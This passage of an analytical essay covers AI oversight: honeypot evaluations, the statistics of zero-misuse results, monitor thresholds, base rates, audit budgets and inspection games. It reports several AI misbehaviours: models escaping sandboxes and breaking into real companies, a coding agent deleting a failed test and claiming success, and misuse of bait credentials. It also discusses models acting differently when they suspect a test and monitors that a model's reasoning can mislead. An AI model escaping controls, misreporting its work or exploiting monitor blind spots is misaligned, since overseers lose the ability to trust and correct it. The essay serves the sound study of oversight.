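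The figure is probably too high. Clubic and Infobae both report that the researchers had tuned the classifier on the same scenarios, so it might miss more misuse in new ones. The replay also covered only one kind of action.

When Anthropic combined the rules, a reporting tool and the classifier, misuse fell to 0% in five of the models and to 0.1% in Mythos 5. The combination also lowered two models' completion rates by about nine percentage points on tasks that they could have finished without leaving the sandbox. A company that has measured both effects can weigh one against the other, which it could not do if it knew only from a single alarm that something had gone wrong once.

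### What zero out of 1,700 means

A misuse rate of 0% in a test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose a model has a fixed probability p of misusing the bait in any trial, and n trials are independent of one another. The chance that it never does so is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

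p ≈ 3/n.

With no events in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true rate were any higher, n trials would produce no events less than one time in twenty.

For 1,700 trials, the bound is 3/1,700, or about 0.18%. If a company gave the model a million more tasks drawn the same way, and the true rate equaled this bound, it should expect about 1,760 cases of misuse. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need three million trials with no misuse.

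The bound also makes the difference between 0% and 0.1% look less important. If each model faced all roughly 1,700 scenarios with the combined remedies, Mythos 5's rate of 0.1% means one or two cases. The 95% upper bound is about 4.7/n, or 0.28%, for one case and 0.18% for none. On these results alone, Anthropic would have little reason to trust the five models that showed no misuse much more than Mythos 5 under the same remedies.

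All this assumes that the trials are independent, and Siren's are not. Its 1,700 scenarios come from only 26 sandboxes, about 65 from each. If a model doesn't recognise the weakness in one sandbox, or never touches the bait there, it may pass all 65 scenarios for the same reason. The tempting texts may also resemble one another, since Claude wrote them.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several members of each household. They estimate how alike the answers within a group are, with a value r from 0 (no more alike than answers from different groups) to 1 (identical). They then divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group, to get the number of independent trials that would provide about as much information. The figures above from Anthropic's reports of Siren don't include a value for r, so the values below are only illustrations.

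| Likeness within a sandbox (r) | Equivalent independent trials | Upper bound after no misuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,700 | 0.18% |
| 0.01 | about 1,030 | 0.29% |
| 0.1 | about 230 | 1.3% |
| 1 | 26 | about 11% |

Even a modest likeness of 0.1 makes the bound about seven times higher. Adding another thousand scenarios to the same sandboxes would then help much less than building new sandboxes. The gap between Mythos 5 and the recent models is so large that it would easily remain after this correction, but the differences among the recent models might disappear.

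Another weakness of the 0% result is that Anthropic had tuned the classifier on these scenarios, and the rule of three applies only to trials that developers haven't used to improve what they are testing. A fairer test would use sandboxes and temptations left out of the tuning.

### Bait and real opportunities

Even perfectly independent trials would only give the rate of misuse for scenarios like the ones tested. Anthropic says that Siren's rates don't estimate how often misuse happens in ordinary use. One reason is that every scenario contains a weakness, while most real tasks presumably don't. If one task in 10,000 offered a similar opportunity and a model misused 1% of those opportunities, there would be one case of misuse per million tasks. A proper calculation requires knowing how common such opportunities are, but developers learn about many sandbox flaws only after something has gone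 wrong.

A model might also respond differently to a real opportunity. The closest comparison is the incidents earlier in 2026 in which three Claude models broke into the systems of three real companies. According to Clubic, this happened during cybersecurity tests, after a configuration error by Irregular, the company running them with Anthropic. In its own assessment, Anthropic writes that the models never stopped trying to solve the exercises they had been given, and in some cases tried to stop the task. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing Claude to carry out a cyberattack. This is plausible, but it also means that a low rate of misuse during routine maintenance might not carry over to a security exercise, where the model is told to break into systems.

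Siren also uses only bait that helps with the assigned task, which makes it well suited to catching an agent so intent on finishing its work that it ignores a boundary. Bostrom intended his fake port for a system that wanted to get out for reasons of its own. Such a system might have no interest in a password for finishing routine maintenance, and could score very well on Siren.

### When the model suspects a test

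Clubic reports that in 43–67% of the scenarios, the recent models voiced suspicion in their reasoning that they were being tested, and Sonnet 5.5 did so most often. The two older models did so in 29% and 36% of the scenarios. The models that suspected a test more often also misused the bait less often, and one obvious explanation is that they behaved well because they thought they were being watched.

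Training is the other main explanation. Anthropic had trained the newer models not to cross boundaries, using examples of good behaviour and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for doing well. Use of the bait fell during Mythos 5.2's reinforcement learning. But Infobae reports that Anthropic doesn't think the training against crossing boundaries fully explains that model's results. O'Rahilly and Kaviani cannot tell whether suspicion makes the models more cautious or both come from training.

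The published figures put an upper limit on Sonnet 5.5's misuse rate in scenarios where it voiced no suspicion. It voiced none in 33% of the scenarios, and it misused the bait in at most 1.6% of all scenarios. Even if every case of misuse fell within that 33%, the misuse rate there would be at most 1.6/33, or about 4.8%, which is still far below the overall rate of 12.7% for Mythos 5.1. So the improvement probably doesn't come only from the model behaving well when it says it has noticed a test, unless the scenarios that raised no suspicion were also much less tempting.

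A model may suspect a test without mentioning it, though. This is part of cheema's complaint in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), a critique posted on the forum LessWrong shortly before Siren. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, or stated suspicion, that it is in a test, and researchers can look for unspoken forms of it in a model's internal workings. Anthropic did this in a separate audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, a judge found that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. The lowest figure for the four recent models in Siren is also 43%, but it counts what the models wrote in their reasoning. Cheema objects that Anthropic says very little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

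The Russian article reports O'Rahilly's remark that, in other Anthropic experiments, Claude sometimes kept to its limits better when it took the situation to be real. A model that thinks the credential is fake may see little harm in using it, and this could explain some of the misuse in Siren. Most people would guess the opposite, that a model behaves better when it suspects a test, in which case Siren's misuse rates are too low. To find out how suspicion affects misuse, researchers would have to keep the task and the bait the same and change only how much the scenario looks like a test.

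## Monitors: thresholds, error rates and rare events

Honeypots cover only the situations that somebody has thought to stage, so developers use monitors to catch misconduct in ordinary work. A system either tries Bostrom's fake port or doesn't, but most actions are harder to classify. An agent that deletes a folder, for example, may be tidying up or destroying evidence. A monitor therefore typically gives each action a suspicion score, and somebody has to choose the score that triggers an alarm.

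### Choosing the threshold

Signal detection theory, which grew out of work on radar in the 1940s and 1950s, describes how to make this choice. Radar operators had to decide whether a blip was an aircraft or noise, and the two could look alike.

A monitor might score actions from 0 to 100, with harmless actions averaging 30 and dangerous ones 60. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, about two-thirds of the harmless actions score between 20 and 40, and about two-thirds of the dangerous ones between 50 and 70. The curves overlap, so an action that scores 45 could belong to either group, and no threshold separates the groups completely.

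The hit rate is the share of the area under the dangerous curve that lies above the threshold, and the false-alarm rate is the same share for the harmless curve.

| Threshold | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 97.7% | 15.9% |
| 45 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 84.1% | 2.3% |
| 60 | 50% | 0.13% |

Moving the threshold reduces one error and increases the other. To reduce both, developers need a monitor that separates the two curves further. The usual measure of this separation is d′ ("d-prime"), the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation. Here it is 3. A monitor with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1% would need a d′ of about 4.65.

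The best threshold depends on what each error costs and on the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous. Call the base rate p. For any score x, let L(x) be the height of the dangerous curve divided by the height of the harmless one. If L(x) is 10, a dangerous action is ten times as likely as a harmless one to get that score. Raising an alarm is then worthwhile if

L(x) × p × (cost of a miss) > (1 − p) × (cost of a false alarm).

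Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a miss costs $50,000, and a false alarm costs $50 of a reviewer's time. The expected cost of flagging an action equals the expected cost of letting it through when L(x) is about 1, which is where the curves cross, at a score of 45. With the threshold set there, the monitor catches 93% of dangerous actions.

Now suppose that every alarm shuts down a large job, so a false one costs $5,000. An alarm is then worthwhile only if L(x) is at least about 100, which happens just above a score of 60. The same monitor now misses about half of the dangerous actions, only because responding to an alarm is more expensive. The threshold also rises when dangerous actions are rarer. If a false alarm costs $50, as before, but only one action in 100,000 is dangerous, the best threshold is again just above 60.

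A very costly miss lowers the threshold instead. If a false alarm costs $50 and a miss costs $50 million, the formula puts the threshold at about 22 at the original base rate, and the monitor flags nearly four out of five harmless actions. Developers who fear a catastrophe need a better monitor or a much cheaper way to check its alarms, because choosing a different threshold won't solve their problem.

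OpenAI sets its first screening stage to catch as many risks as possible, even if this produces some false alarms, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. A false alarm at this stage leads only to a closer automated look. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring still adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it covers.

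### When dangerous actions are rare

People who guard computer networks had already run into the problem of detecting rare events. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) starts with a disease that affects one person in 10,000 and a medical test that is right for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If a million people take the test, 99 of the 100 sick people test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy people. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1% chance of being sick. Most people guess a much higher chance because they forget how rare the disease is, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy.

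If h is the hit rate and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real is

ph / (ph + (1 − p)f).

Axelsson applies this formula to an office with a few dozen computers, which log about 100,000 events a day, including two intrusions. Even a detector that catches both needs a false-alarm rate as low as one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Lowering the hit rate to 70% makes little difference, since 58% of the alarms are still real. But if the false-alarm rate rises to one in 1,000, the detector raises 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of its alarms are real.

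He doubted that security staff would put up with this. Nobody had run experiments on them, but studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would have completely lost faith in a device by the time half of its alarms were false. Half of all alarms can be false even when the false-alarm rate is tiny, about one in 50,000 in Axelsson's office.

Anthropic's review of its own cybersecurity tests provides a real base rate. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed the three break-ins by its Claude models, which it had found by scanning records of test runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. There were 141,006 of these records, according to ZURB's *OpenAI's test model hacked Hugging Face*. One of the break-ins involved four separate runs, so there were six dangerous runs in all, or about one in 23,500.

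Suppose Anthropic had used a monitor with a hit rate of 99% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, both fairly generous assumptions.

- Of the 6 dangerous runs, it would flag 5.94 on average.
- Of the 141,000 harmless runs, it would flag 1,410.
- The share of real alarms would be 5.94 / 1,415.94, or about 0.4%.

Reviewers would have to dismiss about 237 false alarms for each real one. A perfect hit rate would barely help, because there are only six runs to find. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 24,000.

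The same monitor would be much more useful for a common fault. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with programming agents and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in around 2% of them. In one, the agent deleted a test it had failed to convert and then reported that it had converted the tests. The table below shows what the monitor would find among 100,000 cases of each kind.

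| | Base rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding sessions that misrepresent success | 1 in 50 | 1,980 | 980 | 67% |
| The disease in Axelsson's example | 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
| Test runs that broke into real systems | 1 in 23,500 | 4 | 1,000 | 0.4% |

A developer who reports only the hit rate and the false-alarm rate has therefore not told anyone how far to believe an alarm.

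The base rate is also uncertain because it includes only known cases. In August, while collecting records for an outside investigation, Anthropic found a set of runs that its scan had missed. These contained a fourth incident, bringing the total to seven dangerous runs. The company then searched about 481 million records of many kinds. A first pass picked out 9.2 million, or 1.9%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

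The first pass looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which are easier to recognise than an attack. This removed 98% of the records, but the remaining 9.2 million included only seven dangerous runs. If the second pass had a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would have produced about 92,000 false alarms. Searching broadly made Anthropic less likely to overlook an incident, but it also made incidents much rarer among the records left to check.

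Axelsson shows that when intrusions are rare, even a poor detector is almost always right when it raises no alarm. That accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a detector works. In the 141,006 test runs, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have been right about 99.996% of the time.

### When an alarm should stop the system

If every alarm in the example had stopped a run, Anthropic would have interrupted 1,410 harmless runs to stop six dangerous ones. This would be worthwhile if preventing one incident is worth more than 237 false stops. Preventing a break-in at another company may well be worth that many if each false stop wastes an hour of work, but no incident of this size would justify ending a project each time.

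False stops become more likely if the monitor judges each action separately. In one of the Anthropic incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 took more than 2,000 actions in a single run. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per action and independent errors, a harmless run of 2,000 actions would have about a two-in-a-billion chance of finishing without a false stop. Keeping the chance of a false stop to 1% for the whole run would require a false-alarm rate of about one in 200,000 per action. Real errors cluster in similar actions, so some runs would have many false alarms and others none, but a rate anywhere near 1% would still be far too high for automatic shutdown.

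In Anthropic's products, cyber classifiers look for attempts to use Claude for hacking, and a single flagged turn is enough for them to end a session. The company doesn't use them in its cybersecurity tests because the tests consist largely of the activity the classifiers are meant to block. They would flag so much that an alarm would provide little information.

Automatic stops make more sense when they interrupt less. The auto mode in Claude Code blocks a single action and lets the agent try something else, and it consults the user after three blocked actions in a row. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, which can halt one research job while others continue. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that the model stops producing output for the job within 35 seconds of the instruction to stop. A monitor can send this instruction itself. Automatic stops are also faster, which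 matters because an agent may do irreversible harm before anybody has read the alert.

OpenAI has adopted a deadline for responding to alerts, a measure between an automatic stop and an ordinary review. The company announced in August that its most urgent alerts go to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Unresolved doubt is therefore enough for a pause, even if the alarm is probably false. But this relies on people to respond. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language account of the company's later announcement, OpenAI was still working in October on a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert in time.

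False alarms also limit when OpenAI can alert its staff. Diario TI reports that only alerts about the training of OpenAI's most advanced models can reach staff at any hour. Alerts about other work reach them during office hours, and the company has turned off such alerts for internal use of Codex, its programming agent. A dangerous action at night may therefore count as detected in the statistics even though nobody reads the alert until morning.

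OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* explains to outside customers that a flag means an agent's actions need review and doesn't establish that the agent disobeyed its instructions. The monitor can still stop the conversation. A developer can have good reason to interrupt something that is probably harmless if the interruption causes little disruption and is easy to reverse.

### Trusted and untrusted monitors

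When the monitor is itself a model, developers also have to ask whether it will report what it finds. A trusted monitor is one that they judge unlikely to work against them, usually because it is less capable than the model it examines, but it may miss behavior it cannot understand. An untrusted monitor is capable enough to be useful but might be misaligned and fail to report what it finds.

A trusted monitor gives some dangerous actions low scores because it can't tell them from harmless ones. Developers can estimate how often this happens by testing the monitor on known examples, though the estimate may not hold for unfamiliar ones. A misaligned monitor might score the same examples correctly and then give a false score to a real dangerous action. Its measured hit rate would then be no more reliable as evidence than the good behaviour of a system that recognises a honeypot.

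In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that developers often build monitors from their own internal models, and that these monitors are the main oversight of the agents that companies use internally. They propose that independent evaluators working inside a company test its claims about monitoring, and they separate the claim that a monitor could detect a dangerous agent from the claim that the monitor can be trusted. This separation is sensible because a more capable monitor will probably catch more, but developers will also find it harder to rule out that it is working against them.

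OpenAI's tests give some support to the first half of the trade-off. Diario TI reports that monitors using GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those using two weaker models, GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of the advantage came from instructions it had optimised for Sol, so it isn't clear how much came from Sol's greater ability.

### What developers have reported

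After its four incidents, Anthropic tested what some of its safeguards would have done in the first three. The press has reported that auto mode would have blocked 55–66% of actions, but that range leaves out the worst result.

| Model in the incident | Share of actions auto mode would have blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55% |
| An internal research model | 7% |

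All three models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player breaks into a practice computer to retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic suggests that auto mode did badly on the research model because that model's run looked unusually like an ordinary exercise, which auto mode had instructions to allow. In signal detection terms, the dangerous and harmless curves almost coincided for this run. A lower threshold would have blocked more of the attack, but also a great deal of legitimate work.

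Auto mode had done much better when Anthropic tested it on a replay of the misuse from Siren. ZURB reports that in testing, auto mode caught 89% of dangerous commands, while people approving commands by hand caught 14%. These results aren't directly comparable with those from the incidents, which include every action a model took, even actions that weren't harmful on their own. Still, Anthropic concludes that auto mode might not have reliably prevented harm in the research model's case. A developer can't assume that a hit rate measured on one kind of misconduct will hold for another.

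A safeguard's chance of preventing harm also differs from the share of actions it blocks. Suppose an attack needs three steps, the model gets one try at each, and the blocks are independent. The attack would succeed about 9% of the time against a safeguard that blocks 55% of actions, and about 80% of the time against one that blocks 7%. The outcome also depends on what the model does after a block. In a limited number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company once auto mode had blocked it, while Mythos 5 often tried something similar and was blocked again. Anthropic thinks auto mode would have stopped the harm in both cases, which is plausible but rests on few trials.

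Anthropic also tested a monitor that reviews records after the event. It flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only around 1% of Mythos 5's, because Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated in its written reasoning and the monitor treated this as true. A monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate would flag the same share of harmless actions. Anthropic says its monitor would probably have missed this incident, the one that concerned the company most.

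OpenAI published its own results on 29 October 2026 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, a post about its expanded monitoring system. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the system covers every reinforcement learning run and every evaluation involving models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. In July, OpenAI's agents had escaped from an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The first failure was incomplete coverage. Diario TI explains that OpenAI had not switched on its monitors for misaligned behaviour in that test, so they detected nothing there.

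OpenAI tested the new system by replaying the agents' recorded activity to it. In this test, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to intervene. In September the system also detected a new breach, in which a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today reports that the system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

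The replay is weak evidence of how many future incidents the system would catch, because OpenAI had expanded its monitoring in response to this incident and knew what had happened in it. Even if the incident had been new to the system, one success in one trial is compatible with a low hit rate, since a monitor that catches 5% of incidents would pass such a test one time in twenty. Diario TI points out that nobody has published an independent validation.

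The September case is more impressive because it happened during real training and people responded quickly. But it can't be counted with the replay as two successes out of two, because OpenAI learned of the case from the monitor, and an incident the monitor missed might never have been counted.

A replay also can't show whether anybody would have acted on the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs, including an alert from a cybersecurity monitoring tool on 27 June. Thirty hours is plenty of time to stop an attack if somebody believes the alert, which depends partly on how many false alerts they have already seen.

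The reports in Diario TI, The Tribune and Business Today don't include a false-alarm rate, and Diario TI says that OpenAI's post gives no detection rates in figures. Without a false-alarm rate, readers can't tell from the replay whether the monitor is good or oversensitive. A system that raised an alert about every run would also have caught the July escape, and probably sooner. The limits on night-time alerts suggest that false alarms are common enough to matter, but don't show how common they are.

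OpenAI would find the false-alarm rate easier to estimate than the hit rate. Reviewers can check a sample of alarms to estimate the total number of false ones. Dividing that number by the total amount of activity approximates the false-alarm rate well, because nearly all activity is harmless. To estimate the hit rate, they would also need to know how many dangerous actions raised no alarm. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI acknowledges it can't yet confidently measure how much its monitoring misses in open-ended real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that some serious failures may be too rare to appear in routine use.

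One partial remedy is to review some of what the monitor has passed as harmless. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends a random 5% of the activity cleared by its first screening stage for further review. If that stage had cleared 20 dangerous actions, the sample would include one on average, but would have a 36% chance of including none.

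## Audits when reviewers can check only a fraction

After one of Bostrom's tripwires has shut a system down, its programmers can study the recordings "at their leisure", because the system does nothing more until they restart it. Companies that keep their agents running don't have that time. While a reviewer reads about one suspicious action, the agents keep working and the monitors flag more. Such a company has an audit budget, which is the number of actions or flags that trustworthy reviewers can examine.

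In Bostrom's account, people are supposed to act on every tripwire alarm, so it has no equivalent of an audit budget. He worried that impatient managers would override alarms, but not that reviewers would lack time to read them. Yet a monitor can easily raise more flags than reviewers can check. When Anthropic searched its records for break-ins, a second pass with a 1% false-alarm rate would have produced about 92,000 false alarms. One person working 40 hours a week would need more than three and a half years to dismiss them at five minutes each.

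### How attention wears out

Counting hours overstates how much reviewers can check, because people become less attentive as they go on. Claude Code originally asked its user for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. In May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported that users approved roughly 93% of these requests, and that the more requests users see, the less attention they give each one.

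The users who approved 93% of requests may have been reviewing them carefully. If 999 requests in 1,000 are harmless, a perfectly careful user could approve 99.9% of them. To measure how well people review, researchers need to know how often users approve the dangerous requests.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that compared auto mode with people approving commands by hand. In it, 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and partway through each session the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught six that it missed. Adding a human reviewer to auto mode would therefore have raised the share of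 blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users, and Anthropic was making a case for auto mode. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, since the testers had just as little to lose at the start. But hasty testers may also have got through more requests, which would exaggerate the decline.

By August, users were approving 97% of requests to run individual commands, but they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval. Some who rejected plans probably just wanted a different design, but the gap suggests that people still think about a question if it is substantial and doesn't come up every minute. A company can make better use of its reviewers by asking them fewer, more important questions.

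### Random audits and the single act

The simplest way to spend an audit budget is to check actions at random. If reviewers check a share p of all actions, each dangerous act escapes with probability 1 − p. If there are n dangerous acts and the reviewers choose independently each time, all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

This assumes that reviewers recognise every dangerous act they examine. If they recognise only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, a 1% audit rate is equivalent to a 0.136% rate with reviewers who recognise them all.

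| Dangerous acts | Chance of catching at least one at p = 1% | The same, if reviewers recognise 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.14% |
| 100 | 63% | 13% |
| 300 | 95% | 34% |

The last column is still optimistic in one way, because it assumes that each failure to recognise an act is independent of the others. If the reviewers don't understand a kind of misconduct at all, they will miss it every time.

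Random audits work well against small wrongs that a model commits often. An agent that lies about failed tests will probably do so hundreds of times, and each lie does limited damage. A company may also run thousands of copies of the same model. Catching one dishonest employee is little evidence about the others, but copies of a model have the same dispositions, so auditors can count their acts together. If 300 copies each misbehave once, auditing a random 1% of their work will probably expose the problem.

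Checking only a small fraction will expose the problem late, however. At an audit rate of 1%, the first act that reviewers catch is on average the hundredth, so 99 have already happened. That delay is tolerable if the acts are lies about tests, but not if the first one deletes a hospital's records and their backups. The chance of catching a single act equals the audit rate, so reviewers who want a 95% chance of catching it have to check 95% of everything.

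Nuclear inspectors can also check only a fraction of what they monitor. *Inspection Games over Time* (Avenhaus and Krieger, 2020) gives an example with 100 seals, each of which takes five minutes to check. With a single inspection during the year, inspectors have to check 84 seals, which takes seven hours, to keep the chance of missing a violation to one in six. Timing also matters. *Timely inspection and deterrence* uses the term "critical time" for the time within which inspectors must detect a violation if the agreement is to meet its purpose. When an AI agent is about to delete something permanently, the critical time ends before the command runs.

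### Ranking by suspicion

A tax office with a million returns and enough staff for 10,000 audits has an audit budget of 1%. If 1,000 of the returns are fraudulent, random audits will find about 10 of them. Suppose the office instead scores every return for warning signs, such as expenses that are unusually high for the trade, and audits the 10,000 with the highest scores. If these include 80% of the fraudulent returns, the office finds 800 with the same staff. Somebody who cheats once now faces an 80% chance of detection, up from 1%.

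The figure of 80% is invented, but a fairly good monitor could come close to it. In the earlier example, the monitor's scores average 30 for harmless actions and 60 for dangerous ones. If dangerous actions are rare, the top 1% of actions starts at a score of about 53, and about 75% of the dangerous actions score higher than that. If the company could review only the top 0.1%, it would still catch about 46% of the dangerous actions, whereas random audits of as many actions would catch 0.1%. Developers may want to review every action that scores above 45, but if reviewers don't have time for that many, the threshold has to be higher.

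Ranking also creates a gap that random audits don't have. The 80% is an average over different kinds of fraud. A fraud with ordinary paperwork gets a low score every time, so the office will never audit it, even if it happens 300 times. The office can reduce this risk by keeping 1,000 of its audits for returns chosen at random. Every return then has at least about a 0.1% chance of an audit, and the office will probably notice a low-scoring fraud by the time it has happened 3,000 times. OpenAI gets a similar effect by reviewing a random 5% of the activity that its first screening stage clears. Neither random sample is likely to catch a single act that looks ordinary.

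Ranking such acts by possible damage makes more sense. A tax office could audit every return above $10 million, whatever its score. If reviewers can check 1% of an agent's actions and only one action in 10,000 is impossible to undo, reviewing all of those would take a hundredth of their capacity. This approach depends on knowing in advance which actions can't be undone, and a command's wording doesn't always make that clear.

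Auto mode combines both kinds of ranking, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains. Actions that can't do much harm, such as reading a file or making an edit the user can easily reverse, skip the classifier. The rest go to a fast filter, and a slower check examines only what the filter flags. In Anthropic's tests, the filter flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions, and the slower check reduced the false-alarm rate to 0.4%.

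The filter alone missed 6.6% of the real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, but the two stages together missed 17%, because the slower check cleared some actions that the filter had rightly flagged. The test contained only 52 such cases, so the true miss rate for the two stages could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic still recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to the systems a business runs on.

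### Why inspectors randomise

A fraudster who knows what the tax office considers suspicious can try to look ordinary. Game theorists began to study such evasion during the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to check each other's compliance with arms agreements. Dresher (1962), in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, considered an inspector who may examine only a fixed number of things, such as items from an assembly line or tremors that might be secret nuclear tests, while the other side may tamper with what is sampled to make detection less likely. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002), in *Inspection games*, describe the field as an extension of statistical testing to cases where somebody may manipulate the data to conceal a violation, and list auditing and insurance among its uses.

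*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) generalises a game by Dresher in which the inspector has fewer inspections than days and the other side can see when he comes. The smallest version has one inspection and two days, Monday and Tuesday. A violator gains 1 if he succeeds and loses 1 if the inspector catches him.

If the inspector always comes on Monday, the violator waits until Tuesday and gains 1 for certain, and if he always comes on Tuesday, the violator acts on Monday. So the inspector has to be unpredictable. Suppose he comes on Monday with probability x.

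- A violator who acts on Monday gains 1 with probability 1 − x and loses 1 with probability x, so he expects 1 − 2x.
- A violator who waits gains 1 on Tuesday if the inspector has already been. If not, he knows the inspector is coming and obeys the rules, so he expects x.

The inspector does best by making these equal, which happens at x = 1/3. The violator then expects to gain 1/3, compared with 1 under either fixed schedule.

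Randomising helps, but the violator still expects to gain, and a harsher penalty doesn't completely solve this. If he loses 10 when caught, the best x is 1/12 and he still expects to gain 1/12, because he can always wait to see whether Tuesday will be free of inspection. If he can't see the inspector come, the inspector can choose either day with equal probability, and a violator who would gain 1 if not caught expects to lose 4.5 whichever day he picks.

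Developers are well placed to hide their inspections from an agent. Its actions leave a record, so reviewers can choose afterwards which ones to check, as Armstrong advised for an oracle's answers, without the agent seeing the inspections. This works for actions that cause harm slowly. If reviewers have to approve an action before it happens, the agent may be able to tell from the delay that the action is being checked.

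Reviewers can disclose how many actions they will check without revealing which ones. An inspector can announce a random schedule and commit to it, which Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call leadership. Von Stengel shows that in his game, the other side then obeys the rules as long as any inspections remain.

Companies with several projects also have to decide how to divide their reviewers among them. *Efficient distributions of arms-control inspection effort* finds that the best division depends on how quickly the chance of detection rises with effort. If the first few hours reveal most of what there is to find, inspectors should spread their time over all the sites. If a short look reveals almost nothing and the chance of detection rises steeply only later, they should choose one site at random and concentrate on it. A quick check may catch a forged test result, but reviewers may have to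 read the whole record to detect a deception that runs through a week of work.

### When inspection deters

An inspection can be worthwhile even if it finds nothing, because the prospect of it may prevent the violation. Avenhaus and Krieger give the condition for this. If obeying the rules is worth zero, a rational party obeys when its expected gain from violating them is below zero. Suppose it gains G if it gets away with a violation and loses L if the inspectors catch it, which they do with probability q. It obeys if

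qL > (1 − q)G.

In the simplest game in *Inspection games in a mean field setting* (2015), a violator gains 2 if there is no inspection and loses 1 if there is. If obeying is worth zero, the inspector has to inspect more than two-thirds of the time to deter violations. If 1% of cases are audited at random, the loss has to be more than 99 times the gain, so a tax evader who stands to save $1,000 must face a loss of more than $99,000 if caught. If ranking raises the chance of detection to 80%, a loss of just over $250 is enough.

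Only the ratio of L to G matters, but Avenhaus and Krieger warn that people can often estimate L and G only very roughly or not at all. They recall that administrators at the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, wanted a single detection probability that would deter every state, although states have different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett said the administrators were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

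In many of the games that Avenhaus and Krieger study, the best inspection plan against someone who is certain to cheat also deters anyone whom inspections can deter. The inspector can therefore use that plan without knowing which of the two he faces. Developers make a similar choice in AI control when they plan for a model that is working against them, whether or not it is.

### Bostrom's reward tokens as deterrence

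Bostrom had already made a deterrence calculation on page 133 of *Superintelligence*, in his discussion of reward tokens, which he classed as an incentive method rather than a tripwire. The system only has to believe that its risk of losing the next token is at least 2% if it defects and less than 1% if it cooperates.

A 2% risk rarely deters people, but it is enough here because Bostrom also chose what the system wants, which a tax office can't do with its taxpayers. The first token carries 99% of all possible utility, so the system can gain at most 1% by cheating. Under the deterrence condition, with a loss of 99 and a gain of 1, cheating must raise the chance of detection by more than 1%, which is the gap between his two figures.

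Bostrom mostly doubts that the system would trust the bargain. The risk of cooperating has to stay below 1%, including everything that might go wrong on the human side, such as the operator falling ill or breaking a promise. A system that puts this risk at 5% might think it safer to seize the tokens, even if an attempt had a 4% chance of failing. Bostrom thinks that a system outside a box could seize them very easily, and that even a boxed one might be powerful enough. Audits would not help, because the system's reason for defecting is that it doesn't trust its developers to hand over the tokens.

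Bostrom's doubt about whether people can judge the system's work applies to audits too. If reviewers can't tell whether a complex piece of work is harmful, reading it uses up part of their audit budget without raising the chance of detection.

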